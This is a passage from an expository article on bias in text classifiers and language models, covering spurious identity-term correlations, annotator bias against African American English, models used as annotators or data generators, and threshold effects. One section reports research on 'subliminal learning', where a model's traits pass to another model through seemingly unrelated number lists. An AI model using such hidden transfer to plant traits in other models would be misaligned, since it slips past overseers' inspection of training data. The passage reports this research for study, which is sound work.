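Here t is the number of training steps, s is the strength of the feature in the input, n₁ is the number of examples in one class that have the feature, n₂ is the number in the other class that do, and n is the total number of examples. A genuine feature is assumed to appear in every example of its class and in no others, and its contribution grows with t × s² × n₁ / n.

For instance, suppose 900 of the 1,000 examples in one class share a spurious feature, as do 100 examples of the other class. The spurious feature then counts for 800 and the genuine one for 1,000, so the spurious feature outweighs the genuine one if its s² is more than 1.25 times as large. Another 100 counterexamples would raise that threshold only to about 1.43. Yang and colleagues also showed that if the spurious feature varies much less, relative to its strength, than the genuine one, the network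 comes to rely almost wholly on it for most examples. An identity term should vary little in this sense, because a single word looks the same each time, whereas insults take many forms. However, their experiments used images rather than text.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a genuine signal that depends on a combination of two features. With negation, for example, "good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. If all four are equally common, neither the adjective nor the "not" predicts the label by itself. They added a single feature that nearly always agreed with the label, and proved that a two-layer network learns this shortcut first and exponentially fast. The network soon becomes confident about the examples that fit the shortcut, so its errors on them shrink, leaving little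 error to drive learning of the combination.

Even with enough data that the network would have learned the combination if there were no shortcut, its accuracy can approach 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on those that contradict it. The proof applies only when the contradicting examples become vanishingly rare as the number of input features grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when these examples remain a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the combination too but still retains the shortcut. The Wikipedia comments are closer to this milder case, since about 42% of those containing "gay" are harmless.

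Both proofs concern networks that start from random weights. A pre-trained model already has useful features, including ones for negation, so it should need fewer counterexamples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found this when they tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same. Models such as BERT resisted spurious correlations by generalising from a small number of counterexamples, but when counterexamples were scarce, they did as poorly as models trained from scratch.

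### Correlations that a model does not use

A correlation in the data doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested for reliance by first having a language model look for surface patterns in training texts and keeping those that statistical tests linked to a label. A language model then rewrote texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measured how much the classifier's score changed.

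On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10 with its label, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa used it. RoBERTa also ignored three patterns that BERT relied on, so better pre-training seems to help models avoid some shortcuts. In a BERT classifier for SST-2, the film-review data described earlier, removing sentiment words without changing the meaning changed the score by only about 0.3 percentage points on average, so the classifier evidently did not depend on those words.

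Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned both models on CivilComments, a collection of online comments with about 269,000 training examples. They found ten patterns linked to toxicity, six of which contained identity terms, and both models used all ten. The rewriting often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit, but nine of the ten also passed a stricter test on BERT that removed one pattern at a time.

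They also divided the test comments into 16 groups, by label and by which of eight identities a comment mentioned. BERT was right on 92.6% of comments overall but on only 59.0% in its worst group. RoBERTa was right on 55.7% in its worst group, so its better pre-training did not help here. The rewriting test is more direct evidence of a link between identity and toxicity. These figures alone would be weak evidence, because a classifier that misses many toxic comments of every kind also scores badly in some groups.

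### Biographies without pronouns

Deleting a group's most obvious markers may not stop a classifier from using group membership, because other words can serve as proxies. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The first sentence of each biography states the person's occupation ("… is a registered nurse"), so they used the occupation as the label and had classifiers predict it from the rest of the text. Two of their three methods used a separate yes-or-no classifier for each occupation.

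Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier, which considered only which words appeared in a biography, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women were therefore only 11.6% of the surgeons it identified. If an employer repeated the selection on that group and the two rates stayed the same, women's share would fall to about 9%. The mechanism resembles the one for "gay". Words typical of women's biographies are rare in surgeons' biographies, so the classifier treats them as evidence against "surgeon", even for women who are surgeons.

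De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". Overall accuracy stayed about the same, and the gaps between men and women shrank but did not disappear. Before the deletion, the correlation across occupations between the gap and the share of women was 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the method. Afterwards it was still 0.71 to 0.74.

The remaining text still revealed gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, new classifiers predicted a person's gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The most predictive words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". With the pronouns removed, the neural-network occupation classifier put more weight on "women" than before in every occupation.

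The network trained without pronouns also gave "she" a lot of weight in the test biographies, more than the network trained with pronouns did. It had never seen the word in its training biographies, but it used word embeddings learned from general web text, which place "she" near words such as "woman".

A longer list of forbidden words would not solve the problem either. Many words correlate weakly with gender, and some of them also describe the work. For example, "women" may appear in a doctor's biography because the doctor specialises in women's health. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may present themselves differently or have different specialities within an occupation.

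### When a group's size matters

A classifier can also perform poorly for a group because the data contain few examples of it. Training minimises the average loss over all examples. With four men for every woman, that average is 0.8 × (men's loss) + 0.2 × (women's loss), so a change that lowers men's loss slightly still reduces the average if it raises women's loss by less than four times as much. Estimates for small groups are also noisier, because random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples. A pattern estimated from a quarter as many examples has about twice the error.

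Having few examples can also make a classifier more likely to rely on a spurious correlation. In an experiment with medical images, *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) used only 100 positive examples, 90% of which shared a hospital-related feature that only 10% of the negatives had. With little data, the classifier partly relied on that feature. Adding negatives improved performance at first, but a large surplus made it worse again.

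Raising a group's share of the fine-tuning data does not always make a classifier more accurate for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied this share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the total amount of data fixed, for binary classifiers of toxic comments, chest X-rays, skin images and handwritten digits. In the three real-world tasks, going from 0 to 100% raised a group's accuracy by an estimated 0 to 14 percentage points. Neither the group's share of the pre-training data nor the original model's performance on that group reliably predicted the gain.

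What did predict it was how differently the pre-trained model represented the two groups. Let ε be the largest possible difference between the groups in the share of examples that fall in any given region of the model's representation, comparing only examples with the same label. Alloula and colleagues proved that, for two classifiers built on the same fixed representation,

|change in a group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

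If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix of groups can change either group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. When the model barely distinguishes between the groups, it learns nearly everything it needs for one group from examples of the other.

The basic experiments may understate the effect of leaving a group out, because the original models had already trained on a random sample of the same dataset. Training all the layers, or starting from scratch, made the effects up to ten times as large, though they still tended to be greater for well-separated groups. The result also concerns how many examples a group has, not how those examples are labeled. Adding more comments containing "gay" would not break the word's link with toxicity if 58% of the new ones were toxic too.

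### Do larger models behave differently?

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than today's, but larger ones can learn the same kind of shortcut. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews. In the filtered training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had high ratings. The model's accuracy fell on test reviews where this correlation was reversed. The correlation was unusually strong, and tags naming the topics in each review made it easier to spot, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a model would learn a shortcut from ordinary data.

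Using a larger model does not clearly solve the problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters after training on pairs of better and worse answers. In one instruction-following task, raising the share of training examples with a spurious feature from 10% to 90% cut the largest model's accuracy from 0.424 to 0.382 and the smallest one's from 0.374 to 0.358. The largest model remained the most accurate, but its accuracy fell the most. However, the differences are small, and this was not a classification task.

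*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) used records of 471 clients of a charity for homeless people to predict the best housing each client would reach: none; a temporary placement such as a hospital; a shelter or transitional housing; or permanent supportive housing. With only a written prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an accuracy of 0.232, slightly worse than random guessing among the four outcomes. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 0.702, but the largest gap between a group's true positive rate for an outcome and the overall rate for that outcome also rose, from 0.112 to 0.209.

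Lee and colleagues attribute the wider gap largely to the data, which had about four men for every woman. True positive rates were generally lower for women, especially after fine-tuning. A random forest, a conventional method with no language pre-training, had a gap of 0.174 on the same records, which also suggests the language model was not the main source of the disparity. But adding artificial records for women, up to about 70% of the number of men, did not consistently help.

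Two problems limit what can be concluded from the increase. First, the unadapted model leaned heavily towards one answer. A classifier that gives everybody the same answer has no gap, because its true positive rates are identical in every group, so some of the model's apparent fairness may have come from its inability to do the task. Second, the test set held only 15% of the clients, or about 71 people, of whom perhaps 14 were women, spread over four outcomes. If four women had a given outcome, a different answer for one of them would change their true positive rate by 25 percentage points.

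When Lee and colleagues added short summaries of outreach workers' notes to the records, the fine-tuned model's largest gap was 0.097, with an accuracy of 0.686. The notes may have supplied evidence about individuals that the table lacked. But when the prompt also stressed each client's best previous placement, the gap rose to 0.470 while accuracy stayed the same. Lee and colleagues suspect that this detail reflects past inequality in access to housing, though a handful of people could also account for a change that large.

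Fine-tuning does not always widen gaps between groups. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared language models fine-tuned on a full set of tabular records with models given only a few examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned models were significantly fairer in 72.2% of the comparisons, and altering the records to reduce bias before fine-tuning improved the results further.

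## Skewed labels and training text written by machines

Dixon and colleagues' classifier learned to treat "gay" as evidence of toxicity, even though the labels on its training comments may all have been correct. Wrong labels can add further bias. If annotators (the people who label the examples) misread a group's way of writing, the classifier learns the misreading as part of its task. Developers also increasingly use language models to write labels or whole training texts, which can carry a model's associations from pre-training into the fine-tuning data.

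### Tweets in African American English

African American English is a dialect common among Black Americans, with its own consistent grammar. Some words that sound rude in other kinds of English are ordinary in it. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports how Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, scored two sentences that mean the same in the dialect. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%. The logit rose by 5.7, more than it did for the film sentence when France replaced Afghanistan.

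Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled. One held 24,783 tweets, marked as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other held 99,996, marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. A model used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

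Classifiers trained on these labels repeated the pattern. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. With the larger collection, the figures for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. These classifiers were small networks that started from pretrained word vectors, not from a model like BERT, but preliminary trials with other designs gave similar results. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same tendency in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

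The correlations alone don't prove that the annotators were at fault. The creators of the smaller collection had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, a search that would also bring in harmless tweets that use those words in a friendly way. To test the labelling itself, Sap and colleagues had new workers judge 1,351 of the tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each of three conditions. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

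| What the annotators saw | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and a prompt to consider the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to judge that a tweet could offend someone. Only the prompt about race made them significantly less likely to find a tweet personally offensive. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment doesn't show which labels are right, but it does show that annotators label the same words differently depending on what they know about the writer. The workers who label such datasets usually know nothing about the writer.

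Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels, much more for some texts than for others. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that these people were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with how racist they rated posts in that dialect, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and no significant correlation with how offensive they rated them.

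A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found somewhat clearer links between conservative politics and harsher ratings of the dialect. In the larger group, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect, though only about 80 participants were Black and only five posts were in the dialect. Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore not be enough to correct the labels.

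### Five opinions and one label

Dataset creators commonly collect several judgements of each text and keep the majority's answer. Suppose five people judge a tweet in African American English. Three call it offensive, and two, who know the dialect, call it harmless. The tweet is labelled 1, for "offensive", just as it would have been if all five had called it offensive.

The lost votes affect training because the push on the weights is proportional to the score minus the label, as in the linear classifier described earlier. If the label were the average vote, 0.6, training would stop pushing once the classifier gave the tweet a score of 0.6. With a label of 1, the error at that score is still 0.4, so training keeps raising the score, and the classifier learns to be confident about a tweet that divided its annotators.

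Majority voting also makes a minority's judgement rarer in the labels than it is among the annotators. Suppose that one annotator in five would call a certain kind of tweet harmless and the rest would call it offensive. If five annotators are drawn at random for each tweet, the chance that at least three call it offensive is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

A view that 20% of the annotators hold thus determines only about 6% of the labels. More annotators per tweet would reduce this share further, because a larger sample is more likely to match the overall majority. Sap and colleagues suggest that researchers instead model how judgements vary between annotators, or between people with different identities and beliefs.

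### Why accuracy tests miss biased labels

A good test can reveal the bias caused by skewed examples. A harmless sentence such as "I am a gay man" has the correct label, so a classifier that flags it makes a visible error if the test set contains enough sentences like it. Biased labels are harder to detect because developers usually set aside part of the labelled data for testing. The test labels then come from the same annotators, or people like them, so a classifier that repeats their mistakes is scored as correct.

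Suppose annotators wrongly label 300 of 1,000 harmless tweets in one dialect as offensive. A classifier that copies the annotators perfectly gets 100% accuracy on these tweets and a measured false positive rate of 0%, although its real false positive rate is 30%. A classifier that correctly labels all 1,000 harmless gets 70% accuracy. A developer who compares the two on this test set will choose the biased one.

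The tweet classifier with the 46.3% false positive rate had an accuracy of 94.3% on African American English and only 87.5% on white-aligned English. Someone who checked only accuracy by dialect would have concluded that it worked better for Black users. The two figures for African American English are compatible only if annotators had called nearly all of those test tweets offensive. Let x be the share that they had not. The classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of these as offensive, and all its errors together came to 5.7% of the tweets, so

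0.463x ≤ 0.057, which gives x ≤ 0.123

At least 87% of the test tweets in the dialect therefore had the label "offensive", so a classifier could do well on them by nearly always choosing that label. The 46.3% also depends on the annotators, because a harmless tweet they mislabelled as offensive counts as a correct detection when the classifier flags it. Finding such errors requires evidence beyond the original labels, such as new judgements from people who know the dialect.

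### Language models as annotators

Replacing human annotators with a language model does not remove the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on yes-or-no questions about texts. Some texts came in pairs with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English.

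Eighteen of the 19 models called the messages in African American English toxic more often, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. All 19 judged them angry more often, by 15 points on average. The largest gap, 77 points, was for "professional tone", but it is harder to interpret than the toxicity gap because many people use "professional" to mean standard English, and the models may have followed that usage, while toxicity has no such link with grammar. The toxicity test used only 20 pairs of messages, though, and Törnberg constructed them by applying a list of dialect features, so the size of the gap may differ in real posts.

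When Törnberg changed only a person's first name in a short biography, the effects were much smaller, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Every model rated people with Arab names as more employable than people with white names, by 8 points on average, and people with Black names also had an advantage. Yet all 19 models rated writers of African American English as less employable, by 31 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers trained the models to avoid discrimination by name, which is well known, and overcorrected, but did not address bias against dialect. A check that used only names could therefore make a model look safe to use as an annotator when it is not.

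Developers often check machine labels against a small sample of human labels. Törnberg thinks this check is unlikely to reveal the bias, and it would certainly fail if the human annotators misread the dialect in the same way.

Some evidence also supports using machine labels. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked people and models to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. They compared these estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of the group for each of 120 comments. For women's views, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgements.

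This is less surprising than it sounds, because one person's yes or no is a very noisy measure of a group's opinion. If 60% of a group find a comment toxic, a single member's answer (1 or 0) has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The average of five members has an error of 0.24/5 = 0.048. A model that always missed by 22 percentage points would do equally well, since 0.22² is also about 0.048. More generally, a model beats one member of the group when

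(model's average error)² + variance of its estimates < variance of opinion within the group

The advantage is greatest when the group is broad, the budget covers only a few annotators, and the available annotators come from outside the group. Amin and colleagues found that models did worse with some smaller or more specific groups. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, all 16 models they tested became less accurate as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. But some models estimated the views of young men with little education better than those of young people in general.

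People were also better than several models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the models' estimates worse. For a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH", one model reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, when 89% actually did.

When training a classifier, the type of error matters as well as its size. Random disagreements between annotators partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but a consistent error does not, and a fine-tuned model can learn it as a rule. Squared error does not distinguish between the two, so a model could win this comparison and its labels could still train a more biased classifier. Amin and colleagues warn about models that settle on a wrong estimate. They also asked models for the views of a named group, whereas Törnberg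 asked for the model's own judgement. They did not test dialect. Their results support using a model to estimate the opinion of a large, well-documented group, with regular checks by people from that group.

### Biographies written by a model

A language model can write the training texts as well as the labels. A developer who asks for a biography of a nurse already knows the label, so the label may be correct, but the text may describe a stereotypical nurse. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "bias inheritance" to mean that a model passes on, and possibly amplifies, its biases through such text.

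Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise six occupations from 3,600 biographies. The real biographies came from the collection by De-Arteaga and colleagues, with equal numbers of men and women. Li's team replaced 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the set with biographies that the same Llama model had written. Some prompts gave only an occupation, such as dentist. Others specified a gender, an age, a culture or a name, or described two colleagues and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one".

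Accuracy rose on men's biographies and fell on women's with every kind of prompt and at every share. Prompts that compared two people generally had a stronger effect. Li and colleagues suggest that the generated text reinforced a male-dominated picture of these jobs that the model had learned in pre-training. With the plain prompts, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for five of the six occupations, so a simple shortage of women cannot explain the result there. Something in the descriptions themselves may have caused the change, but the experiment did not isolate what it was.

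Li and colleagues then repeated the process over several rounds, mixing new real biographies with generated ones each time. The bias grew, as the model's recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women. Accuracy at recognising occupations eventually declined for both. A developer who regularly retrains a model on its own output could therefore widen a small initial gap, even while adding balanced real data.

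In a second set of experiments, Li and colleagues found that generated data sometimes helped. They fine-tuned the model on answers to opinion surveys, some of which the model had written in the role of a person from a particular culture, then tested it on detecting harmful text and spam in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. When 10% or 20% of the answers were generated, performance generally improved on tasks that they considered only indirectly related to the bias, such as detecting spam, vulgar language and hate speech. On directly related tasks, such as detecting misogyny or homophobia, performance fell even when the share of generated answers was small.

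The boundary between these tasks is unclear, since the "indirect" group includes a dataset for identifying misogyny and another about hatred of immigrants and women. The improvement is therefore evidence that some generated data can help a classifier, but it does not reliably show which tasks are safe.

The direction of the bias also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, its recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men, and it chose women more often for jobs. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also shifted in women's favour, but four Qwen models shifted in men's favour, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. Li and colleagues think that training GPT-4o-mini to be fair may have biased it towards women, and that fine-tuning it on its own text then strengthened the bias. So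 developers cannot assume that generated data will disadvantage the group that has historically faced discrimination.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The biographies contain names, pronouns and descriptions that a person could inspect for stereotypes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student started from the same base model and never saw the instruction about owls, but after fine-tuning it often named owls as its favourite animal.

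Later tests gave conflicting results about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports clear transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to the fine-tuning method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" limits how many independent directions of change it allows. Nief and colleagues saw the strongest transfer at middle ranks and none when they retrained all the weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions at the start of the input. In one test, the student named wolves 50% of the time with the instructions used in training, but only 13% without them.

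*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explained part of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every LoRA rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When the rate was adjusted for each rank, students with the lowest ranks picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all retrained. These figures are closer to the maximum than to typical results, because the researchers chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer. With 500,000 lists, full retraining also transferred the preference strongly, so the transfer does not require LoRA.

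The effect also occurs outside large chatbots and lists of numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports it in Pythia-160M, a model only slightly larger than BERT. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text contradicts that preference. Transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, but there is some evidence of weaker transfer between different base models.

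These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and do not test whether a prejudice against a group can reach a yes-or-no classifier in this way. In Li and colleagues' Llama experiments, the model learned from its own text and was trained with LoRA, and both conditions favour subliminal transfer. But the visible content of the biographies could explain the results without subliminal transfer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a different model rewrite the biographies with the same content, then checking whether the gap between men and women persists.

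## Why two-way decisions expose small biases

Pre-training, unbalanced examples and skewed labels can each make a classifier tend to score one group slightly higher than another. A cutoff turns each score into a yes or no, so this small difference reverses the answer if it moves a score across the cutoff and otherwise changes nothing.

### No neutral answer

The two-way SST-2 dataset leaves out neutral sentences, although annotators judged many sentences and most of the shorter phrases to be neutral. Socher and colleagues removed them from both the training and evaluation data, which cut the development set (used to compare settings) from 1,101 sentences to 872 and the test set from 2,210 to 1,821.

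The GLUE version has development and test sets of the same sizes, according to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023). The accuracy that Hugging Face reports for its sentiment classifier comes from the development set, so it doesn't measure how the classifier handles neutral sentences.

Fine-tuning on such data pushes every score towards 0 or 1, the only two labels. No example has a target of 0.5, so nothing keeps the score of a neutral sentence near the middle, and even a weak association can decide its label. Suppose a country's name subtracts 0.3 from the logit. That would not change the label of a rave review, where words such as "masterful" might add 4, but it may decide the label of a sentence that expresses no opinion.

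A neutral class can keep such small effects from changing the answer. Suppose a three-way classifier gives a sentence totals of 2.0 for neutral, 0.3 for positive and 0 for negative. The usual formula turns these into probabilities of 76%, 14% and 10%, so the answer is "neutral". If another country's name lowers the positive total to −0.3, the answer is still "neutral". Without the neutral class, the same change lowers the score for "positive" from 0.57 to 0.43, and the answer changes from "positive" to "negative".

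### Small differences at a strict threshold

A threshold can also enlarge a small difference between groups. Suppose that the logits a toxicity filter gives to harmless comments are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for comments that mention one group and 0.3 for comments that mention another. The two distributions overlap so much that a random comment mentioning the second group scores higher than one mentioning the first only 58% of the time.

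The share of a group's comments that the filter flags is

1 − Φ(t − μ)

where t is the threshold on the logit scale, μ is the group's mean, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At t = 1.645, the filter flags 5% of the first group's harmless comments and 1 − Φ(1.345), or 8.9%, of the second group's.

| Threshold (logit) | First group flagged | Second group flagged | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
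|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 61.8% | 1.2 | 11.8 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 8.9% | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 2.326 | 1% | 2.1% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 0.26% | 2.6 | 0.16 |

Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrongly flagged comments in both groups but increases the second group's share of the remaining errors. If the groups are equally large, that share rises from 55% in the top row to 72% in the bottom row. Whether the stricter filter is fairer depends on whether one compares the ratio of the groups' error rates or the difference between them. The ratio grows because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster. If real scores have a different distribution, the ratio may not grow.

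### The majority rule

Suppose that 60% of a set of cases are positive and the classifier cannot distinguish them from the negative ones. If it marks every case positive, it is right 60% of the time. If it marks a random 60% of them positive, to match the true proportion, it is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The most accurate rule is to mark every case positive.

Now suppose otherwise identical cases from another group are positive 40% of the time. The most accurate rule marks none of these positive. A gap of 20 percentage points in the data becomes a gap of 100 points in the decisions, even though scores of 0.6 and 0.4 would have been correct for the two groups.

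Real cases usually contain other evidence, which limits the effect. The base rates of 60% and 40% add ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the logit for one group and subtract the same amount for the other. At a threshold of 0.5, group membership therefore decides a case only when the other evidence favours one answer by less than 1.5 to 1.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, noted that a classifier trained only for accuracy on unbalanced two-class data learns to always predict the majority label. They then measured "bias amplification", in which a model's predictions are more skewed than its training data, in two more complicated image tasks. In one, the model identified the activity in a picture and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions.

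For each activity or object, Zhao and colleagues took the gender that appeared with it more often in training and measured how much that gender's share rose in the predictions. The average rise was 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. Where the training share was above 70%, the average rise was 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects.

### What the amplification measure missed

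Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that this measure can mislead because it doesn't account for how common each group is. In the object pictures, men outnumbered women by about 2.5 to 1. Men made up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the measure classed ovens as associated with men, even though men appeared with ovens less often than women did relative to their numbers. The model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, and the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

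The measure also mixes up two kinds of error. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions because the model labelled too many of the people with keyboards as men. Predicting too many keyboards in pictures of men could also have raised the share, but the model predicted too few.

The overall amplification measured for objects also depended heavily on a threshold. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold for "man" until the two shares matched, and measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction reduced it only to 0.021. Removing the model's slight general lean towards "man" therefore removed almost all of the measured amplification in this task.

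Wang and Russakovsky's replacement compares how often the model predicts a class for a group to how often that class is correct for that group. In the 60% and 40% example, it gives an amplification of 0.4. A value of zero means only that the model is as biased as the data, so they consider the measure less suitable for judging whether jobs or loans are fairly distributed.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) applied the new measure to yes-or-no image classifiers. They created an artificial group by turning some pictures into photographic negatives, and varied how closely group membership matched the label. The classifiers showed no amplification when group and label were unrelated, but consistently amplified the link when the two were partly related.

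Hall and colleagues, who tested only images, found that classifiers amplified bias mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. Small networks amplified bias strongly, probably because they relied on whatever feature was easiest to extract. A text classifier could have the same problem, because an identity term is easy to recognise, while toxicity often depends on context.

### A lean towards one answer

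Language models can also favour one answer whatever the input, a tendency called label bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, reported a "yes–no bias". A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action should answer "no" when asked whether it opposes it, but the models often gave the same answer to both questions. Human participants did not show this bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

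In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas, varying the question wording, answer order and answer labels to separate several possible causes of yes-no bias. On a scale where −1 means always answering "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without step-by-step reasoning. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position as the last option.

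GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the same test, so it seemed almost unbiased. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favoured whichever label meant "yes" by 0.42, whether the question was "do you approve?" or "do you oppose?". Reversing the question would not have revealed this. The labels themselves can also affect answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

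A bias that adds the same amount to every logit can change how much an existing difference between groups affects how often their comments are flagged, although it does not create a difference itself. In the toxicity example, suppose the threshold flags 1% of one group's harmless comments and 2.1% of the other's. A general bias of 0.68 towards "toxic" would raise these shares to 5% and 8.9%. The gap would grow from 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points, although the groups' average logits would still differ by only 0.3.

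Huang also found that the lean had the most influence when a model was nearly undecided, and described this with the formula

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here p is the probability of choosing one course of action, and σ turns a logit into a probability. The model's underlying preference, θ, runs from −1 to 1. The strength of the lean is m, which raises or lowers p depending on how the question is worded, and s sets how gradually p changes. With m and s both at 0.2, a model with no underlying preference (θ = 0) chooses the action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. With θ at 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%.

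The same reasoning applies to bias based on a person's age or gender. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), GPT models made yes-or-no decisions about requests from people of different ages, genders and backgrounds. Many requests nearly always got the same answer regardless of who made them, so the paper also reports the demographic effects for only the less clear-cut requests.

### Borderline cases and random seeds

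Answers near the threshold can also change when a developer retrains the same classifier on the same data with a different random seed. The seed is a number that fixes choices such as the order of the examples and the starting weights of the classification layer, so changing it slightly changes the scores.

Suppose retraining shifts each case's logit by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is at 0. A case with an average logit of 2 gets a "no" about once in 30,000 runs. A case with an average logit of 0.1 gets a "no" in 42% of runs, and two runs disagree about it 49% of the time. Overall accuracy may hardly change, because new errors on some cases can offset corrected errors on others.

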